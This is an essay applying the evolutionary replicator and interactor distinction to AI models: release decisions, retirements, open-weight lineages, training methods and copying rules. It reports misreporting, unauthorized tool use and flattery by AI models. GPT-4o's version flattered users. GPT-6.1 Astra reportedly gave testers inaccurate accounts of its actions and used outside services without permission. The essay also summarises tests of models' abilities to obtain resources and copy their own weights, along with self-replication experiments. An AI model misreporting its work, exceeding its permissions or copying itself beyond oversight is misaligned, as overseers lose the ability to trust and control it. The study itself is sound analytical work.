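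This case easily meets Hull's causal requirement. OpenAI says it launched the new version because of the positive signals from users, so a bad A/B test would probably have stopped the launch. If the launched version hadn't flattered people, OpenAI would have had no reason to remove it four days later. The version's behavior in conversations therefore first increased the number of its copies and then reduced it.

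OpenAI's early assessment also supports treating the whole set of weights as the replicator. The company had combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and it thought that together they might have caused the model's flattery. A rollback replaces the whole file, so it can't discard one bad change and keep the others.

### Complaints and failed tests

OpenAI has also responded to complaints. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers within days after an outcry from users. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Through complaints, a devoted minority can have more influence than a much larger number of people who hardly noticed the change, whereas an A/B test gives every user's rating equal weight.

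A developer can also cancel a model's public release before any customer has used it. GPT-6.1 Astra was due to appear in ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, in October 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the model did badly in internal tests of instruction-following, gave testers inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and used outside tools and services without permission. OpenAI cancelled the release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November.

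Test runs, like ordinary use, can meet Hull's causal requirement. A model in a test acts on files, tools and people, and what it does affects how many copies the company will make. But the company designs the test environment, which may differ from the one customers provide. The flattering version of GPT-4o passed its tests and then failed with the public. GPT-6.1 Astra might have pleased many customers despite failing its tests, since people don't always check whether an agent stayed within its permissions.

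### Retirement and the archive

Providers also retire models that nobody has complained about. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company needs the capacity for new releases. The cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number, so each old model that stays leaves less money and fewer machines for the rest.

Performance has limited influence on these retirements. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and listed its retirement as no earlier than 22 September 2027, so it had set the earliest date before customers had produced any results. Anthropic also tends to retire models in groups. All seven listed versions of Claude 1 and Claude Instant were retired on the same day in November 2024, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were retired together in June 2026. If models are retired at a fixed age, differences in their performance don't explain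 which were retired first.

Results may still have a small effect on which models stay available. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest retirement date in October 2026 and was still fully supported in early December, when the slightly older Sonnet 4.5 had already been retired. This could reflect demand for a small model, or only the timing of the replacements. Claude Opus 3 is a clearer case. Anthropic formally retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that many users and Anthropic's own staff were fond of the model's character.

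A retired model may therefore still have served copies. It may also be available elsewhere, because partners such as Amazon set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host. Even a model with no served copies needn't be extinct. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists.

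If Anthropic keeps its promise, the weights of all its released models will last at least as long as the company, however popular the models were. The models can still differ in how many copies are served and how many descendants they have. The promise also makes the decision to release a model more important, because a candidate that never gets beyond testing isn't guaranteed to be archived.

### Downloads and fine-tunes

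When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people decide how often to copy them. The website Hugging Face hosts the largest public collection of such models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collects records of 1.86 million models there and draws family trees from the labels that name a model's parent.

One family tree begins with IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had 18 children. Five were fine-tunes, which developers make by training the weights further on new examples. The other 13 were quantizations, which store the weights less precisely to save space. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, but the family grew to 147 models over five generations.

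A quantization often has no descendants, like the DNA in a chicken's wing. Laufer and colleagues left quantizations out of their analysis of inheritance because quantizations are much less likely than fine-tunes to have further offspring. Granite's children include more quantizations than fine-tunes, but the later generations all came from fine-tunes.

The most downloaded model on the site detected explicit images, but the one with the most children was an image generator, FLUX.1-dev. People who screen images can presumably use a detector as it is, while artists and hobbyists have reasons to train an image generator on their own styles.

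Many people and companies each choose which models to copy. One developer may try three models on her own examples before picking one, while another reads the published test scores and a third picks a model that friends recommend. Hugging Face shows how often people have downloaded or liked a model, and ranks models by how much attention they are getting. A model that has a brief run of luck could therefore gain more copies because people have already copied it. The ten largest model families grew slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, which could be because good results spread by word of mouth or because people chose models that were already popular.

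Separating these explanations would require knowing which models each developer tried and rejected, and how well those models did. Family trees record only the models developers chose, so they are good evidence of differential replication but weaker evidence that results in use caused it.

Laufer and colleagues also found that sibling fine-tunes on Hugging Face were on average more similar to each other than to their parent. If two children each changed two of a parent's ten traits at random, each would differ from the parent in two traits, and they would usually differ from each other in four. The finding therefore suggests that different developers tend to make the same changes, such as dropping support for languages other than English.

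The traits in this comparison came from the models' metadata, the labels and settings on their web pages, rather than from the weights. In about 15 per cent of parent-child pairs, for example, the two models had different licences, but changing a licence doesn't change the weights. We can therefore learn something from the comparison about what developers wanted, but not how much of a parent's weights passed on intact.

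### The starting point for a successor

Closed models also have family trees, but outsiders seldom see them. OpenAI says its updates to ChatGPT start with a base model, which has learned from a huge amount of text. Further training, called post-training, then turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, and each involved new post-training.

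If each update starts again from the same base model, the successive assistants are siblings. The version that hundreds of millions of people use then leaves no descendants, however much they like it, although its success may lead OpenAI to keep using the base model. If each update instead starts from the latest assistant, the most-used weights are also the parents of the next version. The two methods could produce equally good chatbots with different lineages.

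The first arrangement is like a honeybee colony, where the workers collect the food and the queen lays the eggs. The workers rarely reproduce, but their work affects how many descendants the queen has. Hull's definition allows for this. Similarly, the weights in a conversation can affect how many copies a related set of weights gains.

Engadget reports that after GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests, OpenAI still planned to use its base model for later versions of GPT-6. The company would look for the cause of the bad behaviour and use reinforcement learning to reward better behaviour. The failed tests therefore counted against GPT-6.1 Astra's weights but not against the base model's. GPT-6.2 Astra may have come from the same base.

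A development team may choose between base models on much less evidence than a released product provides. Suppose it gives two base models the same brief post-training, then sets each the same kind of coding job 300 times. One succeeds 156 times (52 per cent) and the other 171 times (57 per cent). The standard error of the difference is about four percentage points, so two equally good models could easily differ by this much. If the models are equally good and the team picks the second, the choice is a form of drift, even though the team followed the results.

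A team's choice of base model can matter more in the long run than thousands of extra served copies, because every later model may descend from that base.

### Whether selection by developers is domestication

People either make the decisions in all four routes or write the software that makes them. Some philosophers think this limits what evolutionary theory can explain about AI. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition between companies would subject AI systems to natural selection, which would tend to make them selfish. He relied on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, their differences must lead some to survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring must tend to inherit those differences.

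In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development is closer to domestication. Biologists commonly call animals domesticated when people control their reproduction, and people decide which AI systems to develop and release. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions hold when people choose, but they think Hendrycks's prediction depends on selection being blind. Wild animals often do better by being selfish, whereas breeders have made many dogs gentle by killing aggressive ones or not breeding them.

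They don't claim that domestication guarantees safety, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal machines. They also agree that AI systems copying themselves without supervision could be very dangerous. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry describes Darwinian selection as a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, but he disagrees with Hendrycks about whether commercial competition amounts to that kind of selection.

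Boudry and Friederich also doubt that the replicator's point of view explains much in such cases. Saying that a cocker spaniel's genes trick breeders into copying them by giving the dog floppy ears isn't false, but it adds little to the fact that people like floppy ears. The same complaint might apply to interactors. If OpenAI's managers chose a version of GPT-4o and can explain why, it may seem pointless to ask whether a conversation or a fleet was the interactor.

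But Hull's causal requirement doesn't exclude human choosers. When a puppy growls at a breeder and she decides not to breed from it, she is part of its environment, as a wolf is part of a deer's. Whatever her reasons, she might judge each puppy separately, or judge a whole litter and sell all of it if most of the puppies growl. OpenAI's managers also had reasons for their decision, but we can still ask which features of the conversations influenced it and how the company combined them.

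Human choice creates some cases with no interactor. A breeder can reject a puppy before birth because of its pedigree, and a developer can abandon a model because its engineers predict that it will be too slow. A provider can retire a model because a year has passed. To find out whether results in use caused a change in the number of copies, we should ask whether the people or software in charge would have acted differently if the results had been different. They would have in the April 2025 rollback, but probably not when a provider retires a model on a date set in advance.

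Because of the domestication objection, finding an interactor still doesn't show that the models will become selfish or acquire any other particular trait. That depends on what the choosers reward, and unlike predators, they can decide to change it. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. A relationship between user ratings and the number of copies that held in early 2025 may therefore have changed by the end of that year.

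Boudry and Friederich also point out that AI companies borrow ideas from one another, which biologists would call horizontal transmission. If one company finds a better way to train a tutor, its rivals can adopt the method without copying its weights. Good tutoring then becomes more common, but the weights that first tutored well don't benefit and may even lose users. Someone who tracked only traits could mistake this for the spread of the original weights.

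The comparison with breeders suits releases and starting points better than demand or downloads. When a company chooses a release or a starting point, it compares candidates and has some idea of what it wants. Demand and downloads come from millions of people each doing what suits them, and the total may be something nobody intended. Darwin similarly distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best.

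Boudry and Friederich answer that markets needn't favour dangerous products, citing aviation as an example. Passengers want to arrive alive and accidents ruin an airline's reputation, so competition, together with regulation, has helped make flying safer. But passengers know a crash is a bad result, whereas the people who liked the flattering version of GPT-4o may not have noticed anything wrong with its advice. Their ratings helped it gain copies for a few days, and OpenAI had to look beyond those ratings to see why it should remove those copies.

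## When a single run changes or copies the weights

OpenAI's users and testers affected the number of copies of GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra only through the company's later decisions. A run has a more direct effect during training, when software adjusts the weights according to how the run went. A run could also have a more direct effect if an agent started new copies of its own weights. Hull's definition of an interactor is about copying, which happens only in the second case.

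### Learning from a group of attempts

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning on tasks that software can mark. Suppose a model gets the same programming task four times. The software picks each token partly at random, so the four attempts differ. Two of the resulting programs pass every test and earn a reward of 1, while the other two fail and earn 0. A widely used method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

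score = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The software then shifts the weights slightly so that, on such tasks, the tokens in the two successful attempts become more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. In the basic method every token in an attempt gets the same score, so training also reinforces any unnecessary steps in a successful attempt.

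An attempt's effect on the weights also depends on how the rest of its group did. If only one of the four had passed, its score would have been about +1.7 and each failure's about −0.6. If all four had passed or all four had failed, every score would have been zero and the task wouldn't have changed the weights.

All four attempts came from the same weights, so no rival weights lost anything when the better attempts won, even though this looks like selection. The developer has one set of weights both before and after the update. The software sends the new version to the machines that will generate the next attempts, where it replaces the old one. It would do that whichever attempts had succeeded, so the rewards affect what the copies contain but not how many there are.

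Someone could instead treat habits as the replicators. If the share of attempts in which the model runs the tests before finishing rises from 30 to 31 per cent after the update, the successful attempts have helped that habit spread. This may be a useful way to study training, but a habit is a different replicator from the weights.

### Whether training is development or selection

Dalla Riva calls the training of a single model "developmental optimisation". In this account, selection acts only between whole trained models and their lineages. Training comes between a parent model and its offspring, as growth comes between a fertilised egg and an adult deer. When a fawn learns to avoid a bog, it changes, but selection has not acted because no deer has yet left more offspring than another.

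Price's formula makes the difference precise. The version used earlier for tall and short individuals assumed that offspring exactly resemble their parents. The full version has a second term for any change between parent and offspring, Δz:

mean w × change in mean z = Cov(w, z) + mean of (w × Δz)

Suppose z is a model's success rate, and training raises it from 50 to 52 per cent. With only one set of weights, fitness can't vary with success, so the covariance is zero. The whole improvement is in the second term, which measures change within a line of descent.

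Training can also favour different traits from selection between models. Valid and invalid proofs may read almost alike, so learning to predict the next token may give a model little practice in telling them apart. Developers may still test several models on proofs and build on the one that does best.

The comparison with development has a weakness if the weights are the replicator, because training alters the weights, whereas a fawn's genes stay much the same as it grows. In that respect an update is more like a mutation, although a mutation isn't aimed at improvement. This doesn't make the rewarded attempt an interactor. Ultraviolet light can alter a gene, but the alteration doesn't in itself give that gene more copies than its rivals.

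Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that selection needs neither a population nor reproduction. He starts from a lock that Dawkins imagined, with 23 wheels of 26 letters each and one combination that opens it. Opening it by trying a random combination every second would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stayed fixed once it showed the right letter, the search would take about ten minutes. There is only one lock and it has no offspring, but every gain builds on earlier ones.

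According to Arthur, cumulative selection requires that an entity's features vary at random, that some of its states last longer than others, and that the variation is slow enough not to wipe out earlier gains. One of his examples is Pando, an enormous grove of quaking aspen that is a single genet. New trunks come up within 30 or 40 metres of old ones and survive longer on good ground, so the grove's shape can adapt to the land without competition from another grove.

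A neural network in training is another of his examples. Each update uses a random selection of the training data, which supplies the variation. Weights that produce large errors change a lot at the next update, while weights near the best setting hardly change, so good settings last longer. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, keeps the changes small enough to accumulate. A model in ordinary use fails the first condition because its weights don't vary.

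Hull's interactor has to make replication differential, and weights that merely stay as they are haven't been replicated. His definition of selection does mention perpetuation, and if lasting counted as replication, a rewarded attempt would have a claim to be an interactor, because it helps determine which state of the weights lasts. Arthur doesn't say that unchanged weights have been replicated, and describes such cases as cumulative selection without natural selection in the standard sense.

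His conditions also may not fit this kind of training well. The lock's wheels spin blindly, and the only guidance comes from keeping the right letters, whereas the training software calculates which direction should reduce the error and moves the weights that way. Also, a model that fails all four attempts at a task gets no update from them, just like a model that succeeds at all four, so on that task the worst weights are as persistent as the best.

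Dalla Riva and Arthur disagree about whether to call training a kind of selection, but neither describes copies of one set of weights replacing copies of another. A rewarded attempt in ordinary training therefore changes the replicator without being an interactor.

### Copying the better learner's weights

Population-based training does make weights compete to be copied. Max Jaderberg and colleagues introduced the method in 2017. It trains several networks at once and periodically replaces the weights of a worse-scoring network with a copy of a better one's. The worse network also takes on the better one's settings, such as its learning rate, with small changes, such as multiplying a setting by 0.8 or 1.2. Researchers later used the method to train systems that reached human level in the video game Quake III and grandmaster level in StarCraft II.

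Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They trained eight learners in parallel by reinforcement learning, on tasks that included logic puzzles. Each learner started from the same base model and trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. At intervals, the software tested each learner on puzzles not used in training. If a learner was in the bottom quarter and had fallen far enough behind the leader, the software replaced its weights with a copy of a stronger learner's. The copy could also come from an earlier version that was no longer in training, provided that version's score matched or beat the current leader's.

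When this happens, the donor's adapter goes from one copy to two and the recipient's from one to none. The test results caused this differential replication. The base model gains no advantage over its rivals, because every learner uses the same one.

The reward for a single attempt changes a learner's weights between tests, but which weights get copied depends on the score for the whole test. With 229 test puzzles, one more correct answer adds about 0.4 percentage points, so a single attempt will seldom determine which weights survive. The score also varies by chance, with a standard error of about three points if a learner tries each puzzle once and solves 75 per cent on average. Xu and colleagues therefore replace a learner only when the gap in scores is large.

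Copying weights helped considerably when training started with poor settings. With carefully chosen settings, eight learners trained separately averaged 75.4 per cent on the final puzzle test, compared with 77.6 per cent for the population. With poor settings, the separate learners averaged 40.9 per cent and the population 76.4. A population that copied weights but never changed its settings reached 70.1, so copying alone produced most of the recovery. The eight members of a population share ancestors, so their results are weaker evidence than eight independent successes would be.

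Better settings don't explain the whole gain either. On another set of tasks, Xu and colleagues combined the population's final settings and trained eight new learners with them, separately and from scratch. These learners did better than the original separate ones but worse than the population. The population's advantage seems to have come partly from passing on what its best members had already learned.

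A copied adapter includes everything its donor learned in training. Biologists call this the inheritance of acquired characteristics. A blacksmith's children, by contrast, don't inherit the muscles he built at the forge. Development and selection are harder to separate in AI models than in deer because the same file stores the effects of both.

In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) ran three lineages of language models, with and without competition for copies. All three started from the same base model, which had 1.5 billion weights. In each of six generations, each lineage learned a new skill, such as answering science questions, and each new model started from its parent's adapter. At first Gilestro never removed a lineage, so the models inherited skills but none gained copies at another's expense. In a second version, the best lineage's adapter replaced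 the worst lineage's after every generation.

Without adapter merging, the lineages ended with an average accuracy of 0.796 without replacement and 0.804 with it. Replacement had raised the average early on, but the advantage almost disappeared. No one could have told from the final scores alone which population had undergone selection. A model's improvement is therefore poor evidence that any run was an interactor. One has to check whether some weights gained copies because others did worse.

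### An agent that copies its own weights

An agent could in principle copy its own weights to another machine and run the copy there. A single successful run would then replicate the weights without depending on an average over users or a manager's approval. If one model's runs did this more often than another's because they were better at it, the first model's weights would spread faster. Each such run would fit Hull's definition of an interactor very closely.

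Most agents that appear to multiply do not copy their weights. When the main agent in a coding project starts 60 subagents, it normally sends more requests to copies of the model that the provider is already running. The number of contexts rises, but the number of copies of the weights stays the same unless the extra traffic makes the provider load more.

An agent could also copy weights other than its own. Suppose an engineer asks it to test two small models on help desk questions and install the better one on 40 computers. The agent's run affects which weights are copied, much as a breeder affects which animals reproduce. But in Hull's account of selection, interactors affect the copying of the replicators that produced them, and neither small model produced this run. The test conversations with the small models are better candidates for interactors.

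The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures some of the abilities that self-copying would require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 simplified tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent. Models did best on the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to set up a copy on new machines and to keep access to those machines.

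AISI considered the models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". A real attempt would have to complete several stages in a row without anyone noticing. A run with a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four independent stages would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time, before allowing for detection. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. These findings are about a year old, so they don't establish what newer models could do.

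They also measure ability rather than what happens in practice, so at most they show that a run is a potential unit of selection in Bourrat's sense.

### Experiments with self-replicating models

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, November 2026) compares five ways a language model can reproduce, including copying its file exactly. Hintze tested three of them and relied on other researchers' work for exact copying. Most of his models were tiny, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, and ran in a sealed-off environment.

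| Way of reproducing | What offspring inherit | Source of variation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The exact weights | None | Replicates but can't evolve |
| Retraining from a "genome" | A text containing a training program | Errors in writing out the text | Selection improves copying |
| Copying and mutating the weights | Slightly altered weights | Random changes to the weights | Dies out, stops mutating or improves a little |
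| Teaching | The genome and some of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing out the text | Copies the genome well but the knowledge poorly |
| Copying and fine-tuning | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to those texts | Not tested |

In the second method, the genome is a text that consists mostly of a program. Running the program trains a new model to write out the same text, which then starts the next generation. Over three generations, 43 of the first model's 60 offspring texts were exact copies. The other 17 contained errors and could not reproduce.

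Hintze then started with a deliberately poor copier that made exact copies only about 5.5 per cent of the time. A hundred models competed, each with the same amount of computation, so copiers that used less computation and were more accurate left more working offspring. After 16 generations, 92 per cent of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations accounted for the rise, and every working model in the last generation carried both.

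An earlier version of the experiment favoured models that were quick to copy, whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained its model soon took 99 of the 100 places for parents. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

In these experiments the replicator is the text, and each generation builds its weights afresh, so the weights are more like a deer's body than its genes. In Hintze's third method, the weights themselves pass to the offspring. A model with 10,761 weights wrote a program that copied those weights and changed a few at random. The program's text also included instructions for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Models with better instructions had more offspring.

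This worked badly. The first model handled half of the blocks correctly, and after up to 5,000 generations the surviving models averaged only 57 to 60 per cent. Most harmful mutations damaged the copying program, and at the highest mutation rate most of the 100 populations died out. Twelve others survived because they stopped mutating. In each of them, an error had turned the instruction that changes the weights into a comment, which a computer ignores, so the models copied their weights exactly from then on. This gave them an advantage because none of their offspring inherited a new fatal mutation.

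Hintze also tried teaching with a real language model, the 600-million-parameter Qwen3-0.6B. He trained a child from scratch on the genome and text the parent had written. After two billion tokens, which took about two days on a powerful rented chip, most of the child's own genome texts worked. But on standard tests, the child beat guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did. He concludes that nobody can yet afford to evolve a population of good copies this way.

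An agent that copied its weights exactly would therefore replicate without producing anything new for selection to act on. It could still take part in selection between weights that already differ, as the dark and light moths did. If one company's model copied itself more successfully than another's, the first model's weights would become more common, but they would gain no new abilities unless somebody trained them further.

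## At which level performance causes differential replication

The simplest argument for treating the fleet as the interactor also relies on exact copying. Every conversation with a model uses the same weights, so one conversation can't get its weights copied at the expense of another conversation with the same model. Only different models can compete in this way, so selection seems to act on the whole model in use.

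### The argument from shared weights

Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. All conversations with one model share the same weights.
2. Replication is differential only when some weights do better than different weights.
3. So every difference in replication is a difference between models.
4. The interactor must be found at the level where replication differs.
5. So the interactor is everything one model does in use, which is its fleet.

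The argument is right that there is no selection among conversations with the same model. Hull's definition requires a difference between replicators, and these conversations share the same weights, except when one switches models halfway. If the chemistry student's chat goes well and her classmate's goes badly, the first chat's weights can't displace the second's, because both chats use the same weights.

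The mistake in step 4 is to treat which weights gained copies as the same question as what caused the gain. Suppose a gene has two variants in a herd of deer, one of which makes deer faster than the other, and hundreds of deer carry each. The two variants replicate at different rates, but wolves chase deer one at a time, and no biologist would conclude that all the fast deer together are one interactor.

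A defender of the argument could answer that the fast deer share only one gene variant and differ in thousands of others, while conversations with one model share every weight. A better comparison would be with animals that share all their genes, as the aphids in a clone very nearly do.

### Identical aphids

Suppose a rose bush has 100 green aphids from one clone and 100 red aphids from another. A ladybird sees the red ones more easily and eats 60 of them, but only 20 of the green. If each survivor has ten daughters like herself, the red clone's share of the aphids falls from a half to a third.

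The difference in replication is entirely between the clones, just as it is entirely between models in the case of AI. But the ladybird dealt with the aphids one by one. If it had eaten one more green aphid, the green clone would have had ten fewer daughters, whatever happened to the other 199. Each aphid is therefore a separate interactor, even though it has the same genes as its clone-mates.

Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, uses a similar example to argue against Janzen's view that a clone is one scattered individual. Two strains of bacteria share a dish, and one strain multiplies because it can cope with a toxin that the other can't. On Janzen's view neither strain is reproducing, so this wouldn't count as natural selection, even though it is a very clear case of it.

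Godfrey-Smith distinguishes one aphid from the next using a bottleneck, a stage at which the life cycle narrows to a single cell. Growth restarts from that cell, so a small change there can affect the whole body. A conversation also starts afresh, from the weights and perhaps a system prompt, and its opening message can affect everything that follows in that chat without affecting other chats.

To find out which interactions affect copying, we have to change an interaction and leave the replicator alone. Changing the replicator instead shows what the replicator does. If a developer corrected whatever makes a model misread burettes, thousands of chemistry chats would improve at once, but that doesn't show that weights tie conversations together more closely than genes tie together the aphids in a clone. A mutation that turned the red clone green would also protect all its aphids at once, and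 the ladybird would still have to find them one at a time.

### Whether it matters that conversations leave no offspring

Godfrey-Smith's test for a unit of selection, which he applies to everything from genes to ideas, requires the candidates to pass on their traits when they reproduce. An aphid that escapes a ladybird does this by having daughters. Conversations fail the test because even one that goes well ends without reproducing. A fleet doesn't clearly pass either, since a provider that loads more copies of a model makes the fleet bigger without producing a second one.

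Hull's definition doesn't require interactors to reproduce. Godfrey-Smith rejects Hull's framework as a general theory, but he suggests the idea of an interactor may help with things that recur without reproducing as units. Some acacia trees, for example, grow hollow structures that house ants, which guard the tree. A tree with its ants doesn't produce another tree with ants, but the combination recurs whenever new ants move into a new tree, much as a conversation arises whenever a model's weights are run on a new user's message.

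Ford Doolittle and Austin Booth go further in an account that Prieto describes, known as "it's the song, not the singer". In this account, organisms re-create a pattern of interaction in each generation, although the pattern has no offspring of its own.

Reproduction matters more for explaining how success leads to copies. An aphid bears her own daughters, so it is clear how many extra copies of the clone's genes came from her survival. A conversation doesn't produce served copies of a model directly. Its effect on their number depends on a copying rule, which might be based on the sum of individual successes, a comparison of averages or a few disasters. The aphids show that a conversation can be an interactor even though it has the same weights as millions of others, but whether it is one depends on this rule.

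### Three copying rules

In an invented example, a provider runs two models, A and B, for 1,000 sessions each, where a session may be a conversation or an agent run. A succeeds in 800 sessions and B in 700. Two of A's failures are serious, such as medical advice that puts someone in hospital, and none of B's are.

Under a proportional rule, each success adds a hundredth of a served copy, which we can think of as a hundredth of the machine time a full copy needs. Under a winner-takes-all rule, the model with the higher success rate gets all 15 new copies, or B gets them if the rates are tied. Under a two-strikes rule, the provider withdraws any model that has two grave failures.

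We can apply a flip test to each rule by changing the outcome of one session, keeping the others fixed, and checking whether the number of copies changes. We then repeat the test with different outcomes in the other sessions to see whether the effect depends on them.

| Rule | Result | Effect of changing one session | Does the effect depend on other sessions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | A gains 8 copies, B gains 7 | One more success for A adds 0.01 copy | No |
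| Winner-takes-all | A gains 15, B gains none | None | Yes: if A led by 701 to 700, losing one success would cost it all 15 |
| Two-strikes | A loses all its copies, B keeps its own | Without either of its grave failures, A would stay in service | Yes: with a third grave failure, A would go anyway |

Under the proportional rule, sessions resemble the aphids. Each success adds its hundredth of a copy however the model's other sessions go. The fleet's total is the sum of these effects, so its gain is a cross-level by-product, and crediting it to the fleet would be like crediting the herd for the speed of its deer. A's share of the new copies does depend slightly on how other sessions go, since one more success raises it from 53.33 to 53.36 per cent. But a doe's share of the next generation also depends on how many fawns the others have.

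We can also apply the flip test inside a session. Suppose the titration chat counts as a success only if the student passes her test. Removing the hint then loses the model 0.01 copy if the earlier diagnosis was right, and nothing if it was wrong, because she was going to fail anyway. The effect of one reply therefore depends on the other replies, but the effect of the whole chat doesn't depend on other chats, so under this rule the chat is the smallest unit whose effects can simply be added together.

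Under the winner-takes-all rule, the sessions together decided the result, but no single session made a difference to it. How much one session matters depends on how close the contest is. If both models had a 75 per cent chance of success in every session, a given session would decide the winner about one time in 50. On average, success in that session would add about 0.3 of a copy, about 30 times as much as under the proportional rule. With success rates of 80 and 70 per cent, one session would almost never decide the winner.

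The provider is in the position of a farmer who compares two kinds of wheat. She sows a plot of each, weighs the harvests and next year plants only the kind that yielded more. She bases her choice on the harvests of whole plots, not on any single plant. But each harvest is only the sum of what the plants in that plot produced, and if the plants stood far enough apart, they didn't affect one another. The plot makes the difference to what she sows, but it isn't cohesive in Bourrat's sense. Likewise, the provider's two sets of 1,000 sessions meet Hull's causal requirement but don't clearly meet his requirement of cohesion.

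These sets can also be smaller than a fleet. If the provider tested each model on 1,000 sessions out of ten million, a disaster in any other session wouldn't affect the comparison. Performance would then cause differential replication at the level of the test sample, whose boundary the provider would set by choosing the sessions.

The two-strikes rule gives a few sessions far more influence than they have under the proportional rule. Once A had one grave failure, a second was enough to remove it, even though it did better on average than its rival. Turning one of A's successes into an ordinary failure would change nothing. The rule required two grave failures, and each helped cause the withdrawal. It would be odd to say that they acted as a unit, since they may have happened months apart and any other two grave failures would have had the same effect.

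If the provider withdrew a model after one grave failure, a single session would be enough to cause differential replication. That session would fit Hull's definition of an interactor well, provided its parts worked together to produce the failure. Most other sessions with the model would not affect whether it stayed in service.

### Where contextual analysis gives two answers

Contextual analysis is a possible way to choose between session and fleet, but it needs a fitness value for each individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on units of selection quotes Heisler and Damuth as hoping that the method would put the debate about group selection "on a foundation of empirical research". Field biologists can usually supply the fitness values, because a fawn has a particular mother and counts towards her fitness alone.

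A session has no offspring to count, so the analyst has to decide how many copies to credit to it. Under the proportional rule, one option is to credit 0.01 copy to each successful session and none to each failed one. The regression then gives a coefficient of 0.01 for a session's own outcome and 0 for its fleet's average, so all the selection appears to be at the level of the session.

Another accountant shares each model's new copies equally among its sessions. Every session with A gets 8/1,000, or 0.008, and every session with B gets 0.007, whether it succeeded or not. The coefficient for a session's own outcome is then 0 and the coefficient for the fleet's average is 0.01, so all the selection appears to be at the fleet level. Averaging the two accountants' allocations would make each coefficient 0.005.

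The provider loaded the same copies for the same reasons in each case, and only the bookkeeping changed. The flip test gives the same answer under both methods. With the first accountant, one more success for A adds 0.01 copy to that session's account. With the second, it raises A's average by 0.001, which adds 0.00001 copy to each of 1,000 accounts, again a total of 0.01.

The analysis can also show an effect where there is none. Suppose we credit the 15 new copies under the winner-takes-all rule to A's 800 successes. The regression then gives a session's own outcome a coefficient of about 0.008, although changing any one of those successes would not have changed the result.

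Contextual analysis was designed for individuals whose offspring can be counted, so this problem doesn't arise with deer or beetles, but it does with conversations, which have no offspring. The flip test avoids the problem because it uses only the total number of copies. However, we need to know the copying rule, or be able to experiment with it, before we can say what would have happened if one session had gone differently.

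### When the session is an agent run

An agent run can take the place of a conversation under any of the three rules, but it often has a larger effect on the result. One job in a comparison based on 300 long coding jobs moves the success rate by a third of a percentage point, while one rating in an A/B test with 19,000 ratings of each version moves the average by about 0.005 of a point. Even so, a single job decides the comparison only when the two models are nearly tied.

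A long run also loads the machines while it lasts. The nine-hour billing job may send thousands of requests, so it can help cause an extra copy to be served before anyone knows whether the job has succeeded. If it fails and the engineer starts again, the failure doubles the demand.

The flip test can help to identify the interactor when many agents share a project. Suppose one reviewer had missed a memory fault in the translation of Bun into Rust. Whether Bun then worked would have depended on whether another agent or a later test caught the fault. If the finished program led another firm to start using Claude, that firm would be responding to the port as a whole. The project would be the interactor in that process, and a single agent's review would be one of its parts.

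When a run uses two models, its effect on replication has to be checked separately for each set of weights. Suppose the large model and the small one finish the billing job together, and the customer orders ten more similar jobs. The provider may then serve more copies of both models. But if the success leads the provider to train a successor from the large model only, the small one gains no descendants. The run is then an interactor for both sets of weights when copies are served, but only for the large model's weights when successors are trained.

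### Which rule each real route resembles

Automatic scaling of served copies is closest to the proportional rule, although it works in steps. If one copy handles 200 requests a second, an extra request per second usually changes nothing but occasionally makes the software load a new copy. Over many changes in traffic, the average effect is about 1/200 of a copy. Providers almost certainly scale with total traffic, but it is much less certain that good results bring in that traffic. For the titration chat to be an interactor here, the student has to come back, or recommend the chatbot to a friend, because the chat went well.

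Downloads of published weights also add up one at a time, since each developer can copy them without anyone else's permission. But each developer's choice may be closer to winner-takes-all if she tries three models on her examples and keeps the best. The interactor might then be a handful of trial sessions on one laptop. This classification is uncertain because popularity also influences developers' choices and nobody has a record of the models they rejected.

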